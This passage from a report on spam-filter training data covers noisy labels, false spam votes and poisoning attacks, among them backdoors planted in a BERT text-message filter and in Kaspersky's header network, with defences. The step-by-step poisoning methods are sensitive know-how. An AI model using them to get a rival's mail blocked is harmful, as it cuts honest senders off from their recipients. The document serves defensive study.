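The same paper takes the rarity of such checks as a sign that Gmail makes few false positives. This is weak evidence, because people who don't check can't know which messages they have missed. How often people check also varies. In Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), 52% of more than 1,000 visitors to a specialist site said they checked regularly. MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox* reports a 2025 survey in which 76% of consumers checked the folder,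 but 25% did so only a few times a year and 14% never did. A correction that arrives months later is too late for a company that retrains its filter every week.

### Honeypots and the filter's own verdicts

Google's system partly filled the gap with its own verdicts. It counted spam and legitimate messages from each sending domain and network address, using both automatic classification and users' clicks, and turned the counts into a reputation score. This method labels every message immediately. But when the filter misjudges a message, the false label goes into the sender's record and affects later verdicts. An auditor can't use such labels to test the filter that produced them, because its measured error would be zero.

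Honeypot labels don't depend on the filter or on users' clicks. Nobody uses the honeypot addresses, so the operator can label all mail sent to them as spam. Yet BizReport's *Return Path* says that marketing messages made up 60% of the mail that reached such traps in the third quarter of 2012, and 70% of users' spam complaints. Some of the trapped marketing mail may have been ordinary newsletters sent to mistyped addresses. Since honeypots and user reports both collect a lot of marketing mail, agreement between them is poor evidence that a particular newsletter is spam.

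### Reviewers and language models

An operator can also ask people to label messages one by one. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3% to 7% for this method. They also studied one large case in detail, the SpamOrHam project, which invited volunteers on the web to label messages from the 2005 TREC collection. According to Virus Bulletin (2006), volunteers had to solve a CAPTCHA at least once every ten emails, and the site discarded votes with forged form data.

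Cormack and Kołcz compared two volunteers' labels for each of 80,476 messages and found that they differed for 10% of the messages. If each label is wrong independently with probability e, two labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so e is about 5%. The volunteers also called 59.6% of the messages spam, while the TREC organisers, who had labelled them more carefully, called 57.5% spam. That gap is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably had slightly different ideas of what spam is.

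False labels can make a good filter look bad. Cormack and Kołcz tested a filter trained on the volunteers' labels. Its error rate was 6.8% against a second set of volunteer labels, 1.8% against the organisers' labels, and 0.85% against labels that combined the outputs of many filters. Most of the 6.8% therefore came from mistakes in the test labels.

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, warned that mistaken feedback can harm or even break a filter. Cormack and Kołcz later found that errors in the test labels had substantially distorted the result for the best filter in that study. Filters designed to tolerate mistakes did slightly worse than the best filters trained on clean labels, but much better than the earlier paper had suggested. If a company can check only some of its labels, it should start with the test data.

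Companies now use language models for some of this work, partly because user reports need so much sorting. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's product blog, says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails users report as phishing are false alarms. Microsoft used to rely largely on human graders for the messages customers submitted, which caused delays and "inconsistent verdicts", according to *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025). In November 2025 the company added language models to the grading of reported phishing, alongside its older models and human review, and it plans to extend them to spam, bulk and clean mail. Each AI-generated verdict carries a notice that it may be incorrect. Pinkston also says that a related tool improved the accuracy of verdicts by 77%, but doesn't give the starting figure, so readers can't work out how many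 are still wrong.

In *SpamDam*, a study of text-message spam, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 spam and 100 legitimate texts, all translated into English. It classified 89.5% of them correctly and called 11 of the legitimate texts spam. A smaller model that they had trained for the task was right 97% of the time, so a filter trained on GPT-4's labels would have learned from the less accurate classifier.

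GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones label some things very well. GPT-5.1's labels closely matched the hand labels in the phishing study by Park and colleagues. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the spam in the study by Toth and colleagues, perhaps because it applied a different definition of spam. An operator should therefore give the model a written definition and compare its labels with those of people who use the same definition.

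A model's mistakes can also be harder to average out than a person's. A tired reviewer may mislabel a few messages in a campaign, but a model that mislabels one will probably mislabel nearly all of them.

### False votes that let spam in

According to Google's *User report*, Google trains Gmail on reports of "spam", "not spam" and "phishing", so anyone who controls accounts can supply false labels. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result.

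A sender can improve its reputation by using other accounts to vote "not spam" on its mail. Suppose its reputation score is simply the percentage of votes on its mail that are "spam". Honest users cast 900 "spam" votes and 100 "not spam" votes, so the score is 90%. If the sender then adds one "not spam" vote from each of 1,100 other accounts, the score drops to 43%. Few people look in their spam folders, so honest "not spam" votes are scarce and a modest number of false ones can outnumber them.

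The tactic is older than the attacks on Gmail. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) describes a lawsuit in which Microsoft accused Boris Mizhen and several companies of using phony accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam". In the same year a client of an email consultant suggested doing something similar on a large scale to fix a delivery problem, according to Laura (2010), in *Beware the TINS Army*. ("TINS" stands for "this is not spam".)

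Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, measured the practice using four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers voted "not spam" from accounts they had taken over, which let the spammers' network addresses keep sending for longer. By clustering accounts, the researchers found 1.1 million that were probably compromised.

### False reports against honest senders

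Attackers also use reports to get honest people's content blocked, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. They may want to hurt a competitor, take revenge or cover their tracks. In his clearest example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" against a competitor. He advises checking that reports are genuine and combining them with other evidence before penalising anyone.

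With email, it can be hard to tell an organised attack from honest annoyance. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters*, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google in August 2025 about reports that Gmail blocked Republican fundraising mail while delivering similar Democratic mail. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Warns Google About Alleged Partisan Email Filtering* (2025). Experts who track spam told Krebs on Security (2025) that the Republican platform WinRed was blocked more often because it sent mail in spammier ways than its Democratic counterpart. Partisan reporting by recipients could produce the same pattern, and a count of spam reports can't show which explanation is right.

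Reports now matter even more to these senders. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* (Horne, 2026) describes a Google programme, starting on 8 September 2026, that lets verified political committees avoid Gmail's usual filtering. A committee can stay in the programme only if users mark fewer than 0.3% of its messages as spam, averaged over 14 days. For a committee that sends Gmail users a million messages a day, that limit is 3,000 reports a day. Opponents could in theory join its mailing list and file many of those reports.

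### Poisoning a filter through public reports

Li and colleagues tested how much damage false reports could do to a filter that learns from the public. They collected 76,577 spam texts that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023, and combined them with two older collections to train a filter built on the language model BERT. Anyone can post a fake complaint on these networks, so an attacker can add to the spam examples in the training data. The legitimate texts came from the two older collections, which the researchers assumed an attacker couldn't easily change.

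In one experiment the attacker reported harmless messages as spam at random. Ordinary tweets stood in for the harmless messages.

| False reports, relative to the spam sample | Spam caught | Legitimate texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 6.8% |
| 45% | 97.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 25.8% |

The 76,577 texts came from 60,941 accounts. Li and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker controls at most a few hundred accounts and could reach a poisoning rate of no more than 5%. At 5%, the share of spam the filter caught fell by 1.6 percentage points, and it didn't flag more legitimate texts than before, so they consider the attack minor.

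The test may have missed most of the harm, because the falsely labelled messages were tweets but the legitimate messages in the test were texts. The filter could have learned to treat tweets as spam without changing how it treats texts. Even without poisoning, it flagged 71% of the legitimate messages in another test set, to which the researchers had added many tweets.

A targeted version of the attack worked much better. The researchers inserted a brand name, such as "google", into harmless messages and reported them as spam. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter flagged up to 54% of other harmless messages that contained the brand name, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 1.6 points. At poisoning rates above 15%, it flagged nearly all of them. Li and colleagues call this a reverse backdoor, because an ordinary backdoor attack would use the planted word to get spam through. The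 test messages were again tweets, which this filter already handled badly, so the attack might succeed less often against a filter trained on more varied harmless messages.

A company that wants a rival's bids blocked could plant the rival's name instead of "google". Li and colleagues suggest screening reports for a list of known brand names. That would protect only the listed names, and someone would still have to read the reports, because real phishing messages often mention well-known brands too.

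### Three checks and their blind spots

An auditor can estimate the error rate by having two people label the same randomly chosen messages, without seeing each other's answers, and measuring how often they differ. This catches careless errors but not mistakes that both people make, such as classifying every newsletter as spam. Comparing labels from several filters or language models has the same weakness. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that their combined labels may partly reflect "group think", since all their filters used only the text of the messages.

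*Audits of random unreported mail.* Suppose the 7,000 unreported copies of the spam campaign are among a million messages that the company counts as ham. Someone who reads 600 of these at random will find about four from the campaign, with a 1.5% chance of finding none. Recipients are the best people to ask, because an outsider can't know who signed up for what. The organisers of a 2008 filtering contest asked volunteers about 198,574 messages chosen at random from the mail delivered to them. Even so, Cormack and Kołcz concluded that the answers had about as many random errors as the SpamOrHam labels.

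An audit of delivered mail also misses ham in the spam folder. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent, deals with this by sometimes asking recipients about messages that the existing filter classified as spam. An audit of this size is unlikely to find a small targeted attack. If ten labels in a million are false, a sample of 600 has a 0.6% chance of including one of them.

*Comparison by account age and volume.* The auditor checks whether new or unusually active accounts label a sender's mail differently from other accounts. If accounts less than a month old label 90% of it ham and older accounts label 5% of it ham, someone is probably voting with fake accounts. But the accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found had real owners and could have been years old. An attacker with enough accounts can also keep the volume from each one normal. In SpamDam's collection, a poisoning rate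 of 1% is about 766 messages. An attacker with 500 accounts would post about 1.5 messages from each, close to the average of 1.3 for all accounts. At 5%, each account would post nearly eight, which would be easier to notice.

Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike can catch attackers who pass the age and volume tests. Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that is the share of honest accounts flagged by mistake, a provider with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them, so ignoring flagged accounts' votes would be safer than closing the accounts. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes relying on reporters with a good record. An attacker can build such a record by honestly reporting other people's spam, but capping each user's contribution would limit what the attacker gains.

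Li and colleagues also tested an attack that no search for false labels would catch. They inserted a brand name into real spam and put it back into the training sample with its correct label, so two careful reviewers would agree that every added message was spam. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, the filter still wrongly flagged many harmless messages that mentioned the brand, and its overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

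## How correctly labelled mail can still corrupt a filter

Planting a brand name in real spam is a clean-label attack, a term used in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data. The attacker changes the content of the training examples but leaves their labels correct.

A clean-label attack is easy to set up with spam. The attacker writes an unsolicited message, fills it with words from ordinary business letters and sends it to the victim, who correctly labels it spam. But the training sample now contains spam with a vocabulary that other spam rarely has, so it no longer represents live mail, which violates the stationarity assumption.

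People argued for years about whether this could work in practice. Graham-Cumming noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that their answers seemed to depend on what they sold. Two companies whose filters did not rely on word statistics claimed that poisoning worked, while the makers of word-counting filters claimed that it did not.

In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University ran an early test of whether added words could make a filter block legitimate mail. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share of legitimate mail among the messages it flagged rose from 16% to 33%.

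### A whole dictionary in every message

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. They assumed that an attacker can get mail into the victim's training sample and write any text in it, but can't choose the headers. They also assumed that the victim always trains on the attacker's messages as spam.

Training only on the filter's mistakes may not keep such messages out of the training data, since the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

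The mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, which has 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. The researchers drew training samples of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages to them. They then measured the filter's errors on ham it hadn't trained on. In their dictionary attack, every attack message contains an entire word list. One list was an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words. The other was the 90,000 most common words in posts to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, so it included slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks.

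When 101 messages containing the Usenet list made up about 1% of the sample, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham. The spelling dictionary did less damage, presumably because it lacks many of the words people write. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible token, and the filter soon labelled all ham as spam. None of these attacks had much effect on how the filter handled spam. At these error rates, most people would be better off switching the filter off, which may be what the spammer wants.

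The 1% figure is a share of messages, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's share of tokens is much larger. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. These figures imply that an original message averaged about 290 tokens, so one Usenet attack message was as long as 300 ordinary ones. Even with 101 attack messages, the attacker had written about three quarters of the tokens in the training sample.

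Justin Mason, one of the researchers behind the Dalhousie study, responded to the paper on the SpamBayes mailing list. In *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), he wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested that limiting the number of tokens per message might help. With a limit of 300 tokens, the attacker would need 300 messages to send the whole Usenet list once and more than 30,000, three times the size of the original sample, to send it 101 times. An attacker who knows which words matter could use a much shorter list.

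### Why rare words are easy to move

Suppose a SpamBayes filter is trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, with the usual smoothing strength of 1. A product name that occurs in 10 ham messages and no spam has a score of about 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain the name. It now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam training messages, or 1.96%, and in 10 of 5,000 ham messages, or 0.2%. Its raw score is 1.96/(1.96 + 0.2), or 0.907, and smoothing brings that to 0.90, which is strong evidence of spam.

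The same 100 messages have almost no effect on a common word. If a word occurs in 2,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, its raw score is 0.33. The attack raises its spam count to 1,100 and its score to 0.35.

| Where the word occurs in the original sample | Score before | After 10 planted messages | After 100 planted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ham, no spam | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 10 ham, no spam | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
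| 100 ham, no spam | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 ham, 1,000 spam | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

When the sample has about as much spam as ham, a word becomes neutral once it appears in as many spam messages as ham messages. The attacker can therefore neutralise the product name with ten messages, but would need about 1,670 for the common word.

A few rare words can determine how a filter classifies a whole message. Suppose a customer's order contains five words like the product name and five like the common word, and the filter ignores the rest. Before the attack, the order scores 0.002 and the filter delivers it. After the attacker plants 100 messages, it scores 0.91, just above the default threshold for spam.

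The next message will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in it. Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its popularity rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. There are so many rare words that together they make up a good part of any text.

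Suppose the rule holds exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. In 5,000 messages of 200 words each, the 10,000th most common word would appear about nine times, roughly as often as the product name. Rarer words would make up about 14% of the words in the mail, or 28 words in a typical message. An attacker who doesn't know which of these rarer words a message will contain can plant all of them.

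SpamBayes scores each token separately, so adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the other words' scores. Nelson and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word, while one who knows the text of an upcoming message needs to include only the words in it.

### Blocking one particular message

The second approach is a focused attack. Someone who wants to hide a rival's bid can guess much of what it will contain, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. Guessing is easier if earlier bids followed a template.

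To test this, Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. For each target they added 300 attack messages with the words the attacker had guessed and the header of a real spam message. When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter's verdict changed on 60% of the targets. With only 20 targets, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

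Fewer messages did less damage. When the attacker sent 100 messages and had a 50% chance of guessing each word in the target, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The group later repeated the experiment with target messages of more than 100 tokens and a training sample of 10,000. An attacker who knew half the target's tokens needed only 101 messages to change the filter's verdict more than 90% of the time. Short messages, which contain fewer words to guess, may have made the attack look weaker in the first experiment.

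An attacker who guesses only some of the words can still be effective, because the guessed words' spam scores rise much more than the other words' scores fall. If 300 attack messages are added to a sample of 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam messages, a word that occurs in 10 ham messages, no original spam and all 300 attack messages rises from 0.05 to 0.96. A word that the attacker missed and that occurs in 100 messages of each class falls from 0.50 to 0.47, because the attack messages enlarge the spam class without containing the word, which leaves it in a smaller share of spam.

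### Flooding the filter with nonsense words

That small loss can be the purpose of an attack. Graham-Cumming reasoned that enough spam without the usual spam words would make those words look less typical of spam, so real spam would get through.

He tested the idea on a simple word-counting filter that automatically retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label. He used his own mail, 6,658 ham and 3,417 spam messages, and mixed in extra spam messages, each with a real spam header and a body of one random eight-letter word. The filter correctly classified these as spam and trained on them.

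Before the attack, the filter caught 99.8% of the real spam. After the attacker sent 341,700 one-word messages, a hundred for every real spam message, it caught slightly under 97%. The attacker had sent nearly 3,400 messages for each extra spam message that got through. The filter had also become slightly better at recognising ham. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

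SpamBayes would be hard to attack this way too. In a sample of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, a token that occurs in 1,000 spam and 100 ham scores 0.91. Lowering that score to 0.48 would take 50,000 one-word messages. The score of a token that never occurs in ham wouldn't change, because the size of the spam class cancels out.

Two years later, the dictionary attack did far more damage with only 101 messages, partly because turning ham words into spam words is easier than diluting spam words. But each of its messages also contained 90,000 words instead of one, so message counts alone are a poor measure of how much an attacker has to send.

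### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Attackers can poison features other than words. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes experiments in which the security company Kaspersky attacked a neural network in its own mail filter. The network, DeepQuarantine, holds back suspicious messages while analysts and automatic services write new detection rules. When a message leaves quarantine, the filter scans it again and either blocks or delivers it.

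DeepQuarantine ignores a message's text and uses the order of its technical header lines, along with the contents of two of them, the Message-Id (a unique identifier) and the X-Mailer (the name of the mail program). These depend on the sender's software, so they can reveal a spammer's tools, but a spammer can also forge them.

Kaspersky trains the network on message headers, using verdicts from the rest of the filter as labels. It collects the headers and verdicts from the scanned mail of customers who have agreed to share data.

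The imagined attacker wants a rival company's mail to be quarantined. They find out what headers the rival's mail has, then send Kaspersky's customers spam with similar headers and something blatant in the body, such as a known phishing link. The filter correctly labels these messages as spam. But DeepQuarantine uses only the headers, and judging by those, a lot of spam now looks like the rival's mail.

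Kaspersky simulated this by adding forged headers to clean data, in amounts from 0.1% to 10% of the sample. The researchers put the same proportion into the training and test samples, because in practice both would come from the same stream of mail. They then measured precision, recall and the network's confidence that the company's real mail belonged in quarantine.

In the first experiment, the forged identifiers contained the company's domain name and a random string of the right length. Once messages with these identifiers made up more than about 5% of the sample, the network tended strongly to quarantine the company's mail. Precision and recall hardly changed, so the damaged network could have passed its tests and gone into use. But Kaspersky may train on more than 100 million messages, so an attacker would need over 5 million forged ones, and the researchers thought their monitoring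 would probably detect that many.

Some mail programs put the time of sending into the Message-Id. In the second experiment, the forged identifiers carried the date Kaspersky would release the new network. This is a backdoor attack, in which a planted marker triggers the wrong verdict. Forging the identifiers in 0.1% of the sample was enough to make the network treat the company's mail on that date as suspicious, and precision and recall again looked normal. In a sample of 100 million, 0.1% is 100,000 messages, a fiftieth of what the plain attack needed.

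The SpamBayes filters that learned to treat 2001 as a sign of ham had made the same kind of mistake by accident.

Planting too much made the backdoor less precise. At 1%, the network relied mostly on the timestamp and began to quarantine mail from other companies whose identifiers also started with a timestamp. Complaints from several companies would be easier to notice than complaints from one, so an attacker has a reason to plant less.

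An outsider is unlikely to know the release date, so in the third experiment the forged timestamps were set a year after it. The tests before release showed no sign of the attack. Trying the new network on a small group of customers wouldn't reveal it either, because the marker wouldn't appear in anyone's mail until long after the trial ended.

These experiments show that an attacker needs to know only which headers the network uses and where its labels come from, not how it works inside. The researchers wrote the forged headers straight into the data, so the experiments didn't test how hard it would be to deliver the spam. A real attacker would have to get it to enough customers who share data, from enough different addresses that Kaspersky couldn't discard it as a group. Securelist suggests that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could provide the addresses.

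The article also warns that a biased network could cut off correspondence between the company and Kaspersky's customers. Given how the article describes quarantine, delay is more likely, because the filter delivers a message if no new rule applies to it. A delay may still be enough to make a bid miss its deadline.

### Why the test results stayed good

Precision and recall can fail to reveal a targeted attack because the victim's mail is a tiny part of the test sample, and because the sample also includes the planted messages, which count as successes when the filter catches them.

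Suppose a test sample has 50,000 spam messages and 50,000 legitimate ones, including 20 legitimate messages from the company under attack. The filter catches 99% of the spam and flags 1% of the legitimate mail, but none of the company's. The attacker then adds 5,000 messages to the sample. The new filter flags all 5,000 and all 20 of the company's messages.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
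|---|---|---|
| Spam in the test sample | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Spam caught | 49,500 | 54,500 |
| Legitimate messages flagged | 500 | 520 |
| Recall | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Precision | 99.0% | 99.1% |

Recall and precision have both improved slightly, although the filter now blocks everything the company sends. Removing the planted messages from the test sample would hardly help reveal this. Recall would be 99.0% again and precision would be 98.96%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. With a delayed marker, precision would not drop at all, because none of the 20 test messages would carry the future date.

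A dictionary attack would show up in any test that includes a fair amount of ham. To see a focused attack, a tester has to check results for individual senders or topics, and the test has to include mail from the targeted sender or on the targeted topic.

### A little more each week

An attacker can also spread the poisoned data over several rounds of retraining. The clearest experiment used network traffic rather than mail. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that monitors a backbone network for unusual surges, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a target with traffic.

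The detector learns what normal traffic looks like from unlabelled past measurements, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. The detector raises an alarm if current traffic departs too far from those patterns.

An attacker who controls one entry point to the network can exploit this by adding traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to attack. If the volume of chaff varies a lot, the detector learns to treat big swings on that route as normal. The researchers tested this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. A week of chaff that raised traffic along the route by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% increase in traffic raised it to 24%.

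The slower version is called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. Huang and colleagues describe how it works when the operator retrains the detector every week:

1. The attacker adds a small amount of chaff, and the current detector accepts most of it.
2. The operator removes everything that the detector flagged and trains a new detector on the rest, which includes the accepted chaff.
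3. The new detector tolerates slightly bigger swings on the route, so the attacker adds slightly more chaff the next week.
4. After several weeks the attacker stops adding chaff and launches the real attack.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that when volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Slower growth takes longer but is harder to notice.

Cleaning the data each week doesn't prevent this, because the detector that does the cleaning is the one the attacker is changing. A simpler detector, for example, might accept a week's traffic if it is no more than 10% above the previous week's. It would reject a sudden doubling, but an attacker who adds 9% every week can more than double the traffic in nine weeks without breaking the rule.

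Keeping old data makes the attacker's job harder. Huang and colleagues report earlier work on a detector that measures distance from the average of all its past data. If the detector never discards old data, the number of points an attacker must plant grows exponentially with how far they want to move the average. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. A spam filter that gave ten-year-old mail the same weight as last week's would be hard to poison but bad at recognising new spam.

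None of these researchers tried the gradual attack on a mail filter, so its strength there is uncertain. But the attack works because one version's verdicts affect what the next version learns, and this is often true of mail filters.

A poisoned mail filter could therefore continue the damage by itself. Suppose the imaginary company gets ten legitimate messages a week that mention a certain supplier, and retrains on each week's mail alone, with equal amounts of spam and ham. An attacker's correctly labelled spam has made the supplier's name look suspicious, so five of the ten messages go to the spam folder. If nobody rescues them, they enter the next training sample wrongly labelled as spam. Even if the attacker has stopped, the name then appears in five ham and five spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.5. If all ten go to the spam folder, the name scores 0.95.

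### Filters that combine many signals

The 2008 experiments used a filter that classifies mail by its tokens alone. Nelson and colleagues expected similar attacks to work on BogoFilter, another free filter, and on the learning part of SpamAssassin, because both use much the same algorithm as the filter they tested. They also noted that SpamAssassin combines the learned score with other components of a broader system.

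That limits the damage without removing it. Suppose a filter adds up points from several checks and blocks a message at 5 points, and the word counts can contribute at most 3. Poisoned word counts alone can't block a message that passes every other check, but they can block one that already has 2 points, perhaps because it came from a small firm with a badly set up mail server. The attack works mainly against senders whose mail was already close to the threshold.

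Having many signals helps less if they all learn from the same mail. An attacker can send one message that contains a rival's product names, imitates its headers and links to its website. If the filter's components for words, headers and links all train on that message as spam, it shifts all three signals. One component can also depend on the verdicts of others. In Kaspersky's experiment, DeepQuarantine learned from correct verdicts made by other parts of the filter.

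A signal that the attacker can't forge, such as the supplier's cryptographic signature, is more useful. Spam that imitates the supplier lacks it, so a filter that gives weight to the signature can learn to tell that spam from the supplier's real mail. The filter has to consider the signature together with the name, because a filter that treats each token as independent evidence would still raise the spam score of the supplier's name.

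A large training sample is another partial protection. To supply 1% of the sample, an attacker needs about a hundred messages at a small company and a million at a provider that trains on 100 million. A dictionary attack on such a provider would be expensive and conspicuous. But a focused attack on a filter that counts words depends on how often the targeted words occur in honest mail, not on the size of the whole sample. If a small firm's name occurs in 10 of 50 million ham messages and in none of 50 million spam messages, about ten planted messages still make the name neutral. Removing rare words from the filter's vocabulary would prevent this, but the filter would lose whatever honest evidence they provide.

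Neural networks don't count words one by one, so that arithmetic doesn't directly apply to them. The attack on DeepQuarantine needed 100,000 planted messages in a sample of 100 million, even with a marker. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn a false rule from a small share of correctly labelled mail, but it tested only one network, which reads only headers, so it is weak evidence about filters that read the whole message.

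There is little sign that spammers have used these methods widely. In 2008 Mason had seen no such attack in the four years since the Dalhousie study. The Berkeley researchers later published a few real messages from 2006 to 2010 that were long lists of words with no sales pitch, some full of rare words. These look like dictionary attacks, but nobody established what their senders wanted, and there were too few to poison a large provider's filter.

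The lack of reports is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because a company that never receives a supplier's bid may assume the supplier didn't send one.

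## Retraining and releasing a filter whose data may be wrong

Old filters go out of date, so an operator has to release new ones even when unsure that the training mail is clean. The table lists, in order, the eight steps that the imaginary company with one SpamBayes filter would take each week. Each step adds an assumption, which belongs in the company's table of assumptions.

| Step | What it catches | What it costs | Assumption it adds |
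|---|---|---|---|
| Cap what one user or address can contribute | Bulk planting and false votes from a few sources | Busy honest senders count for too little | Accounts and addresses are expensive to get |
| Screen candidate messages | Messages that do visible harm on their own | Computing time and some good messages | The mail used to judge harm is clean and typical |
| Train with a method that limits each message's effect | Small amounts of planted mail | Slower learning, and less use of rare words | The planted share is small |
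| Test on a trusted set | Broad damage, and damage to senders in the set | Hours of reading, repeated as the set ages | Nobody has tampered with the set, and it still resembles live mail |
| Compare with the previous version | Sudden changes | Someone must read many innocent changes | The previous version was sound |
| Simulate attacks | Weaknesses that someone has thought of | A training run for each scenario | Real attackers resemble the imagined ones |
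| Release to a few people first | Errors that the tests missed | Everyone else keeps the old filter for longer | The damage shows in those people's mail during the trial |
| Keep old versions and their data | Nothing, but it shortens the damage | Storage, and a privacy risk | Someone notices, and a clean version exists |

### Capping what one source can contribute

To stop a few users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, Bursztein suggests limiting the number of examples from each source or giving each further example from the same source less weight. If the nth message from an address has weight 1/n, a hundred messages from that address count as much as about 5.2 messages from different addresses.

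If the company trains on at most five messages a week from any address, a dictionary attack with 101 messages needs 21 addresses to get them all into training in one week. A botnet has far more than that. A focused attack can need only two addresses, because ten planted messages neutralise a name that occurs in ten ham messages.

The cap also makes the sample less representative. If a customer sends 200 orders a week, they would count as only five messages, so words typical of orders would look rarer in ham than they are.

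### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues devised a rule for screening candidate training messages, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They drew 20 messages for training and 50 for checking. They trained one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, then counted how many more of the 50 the second filter got wrong. They repeated this for five draws and rejected the candidate if the average increase in errors was too large. The training sample has to be tiny because one message in 10,000 would usually have too small an effect to measure.

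The rule caught every dictionary-attack message. Training on any one of them reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any cut-off between those figures separated the two groups. But the test included only 120 ordinary spam messages. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2.5%, or about 125 false alarms a week if 5,000 spam messages arrive.

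RONI could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam, because they target a message that has not arrived yet. Earlier mail from the same supplier might reveal the attack, but if a pool of 10,000 messages contains ten of these, the chance that at least one appears in the 50-message checking set is only 5%, or 22% over five draws. An operator could deliberately add old bids to the checking set, which might help if new bids reuse their wording, though Nelson and colleagues did not test this.

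In a later test, Huang and colleagues trained a filter on 1,000 unscreened messages, and it classified 98% of ham and 80% of spam correctly. After they removed the messages that RONI rejected, the figures were 95% and 87%. They consider this a minor effect. For a company that receives 5,000 of each kind a week, the change would mean 350 fewer errors on spam and 150 more on ham. If an error on ham is ten times as bad, as Graham thought, the screened filter is worse, though some of the errors on ham may be "unsure" verdicts, which do less harm than sending the message to the spam folder. Accuracy may have fallen on ham and risen on spam because RONI rejected ham that shares words with spam.

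### Screening for messages that look odd

A more common kind of screening removes training messages that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such methods in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One measures how far a message is from the average of its class, and another how far it is from its fifth nearest neighbour. Published attacks failed against these methods because the people who designed the attacks had not planned for this screening.

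Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that got past screening. An isolated planted message is far from its neighbours, but planting messages in a cluster gives each one close neighbours, so none looks odd. To get past the less sensitive methods, they searched for the most damaging messages that would still pass. Planted data equal to 3% of the clean sample raised a linear filter's error on Enron mail from 3% to 24%.

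The attacker in this experiment knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The screening was also automatic, and a person might have noticed that the planted messages made no sense. But the experiment undermines a common reason for trusting such screens, the assumption that harmful data must look unusual.

Screening has improved since then, at least for other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a method for data combining images and text caught 98.4% of planted examples and discarded 5.4% of clean ones, averaged over 19 poisoned collections. At those rates, a sample with 100 planted messages and 9,900 clean ones would lose 98 of the planted ones and about 535 of the clean ones. Losing 5% of the mail at random would hardly matter, but if the lost messages were the most unusual ones, they could include the first examples of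 a new kind of spam.

### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the planted mail in the training sample. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so ham may still score lower than spam. Thresholds that adjust to the scores could then separate the two.

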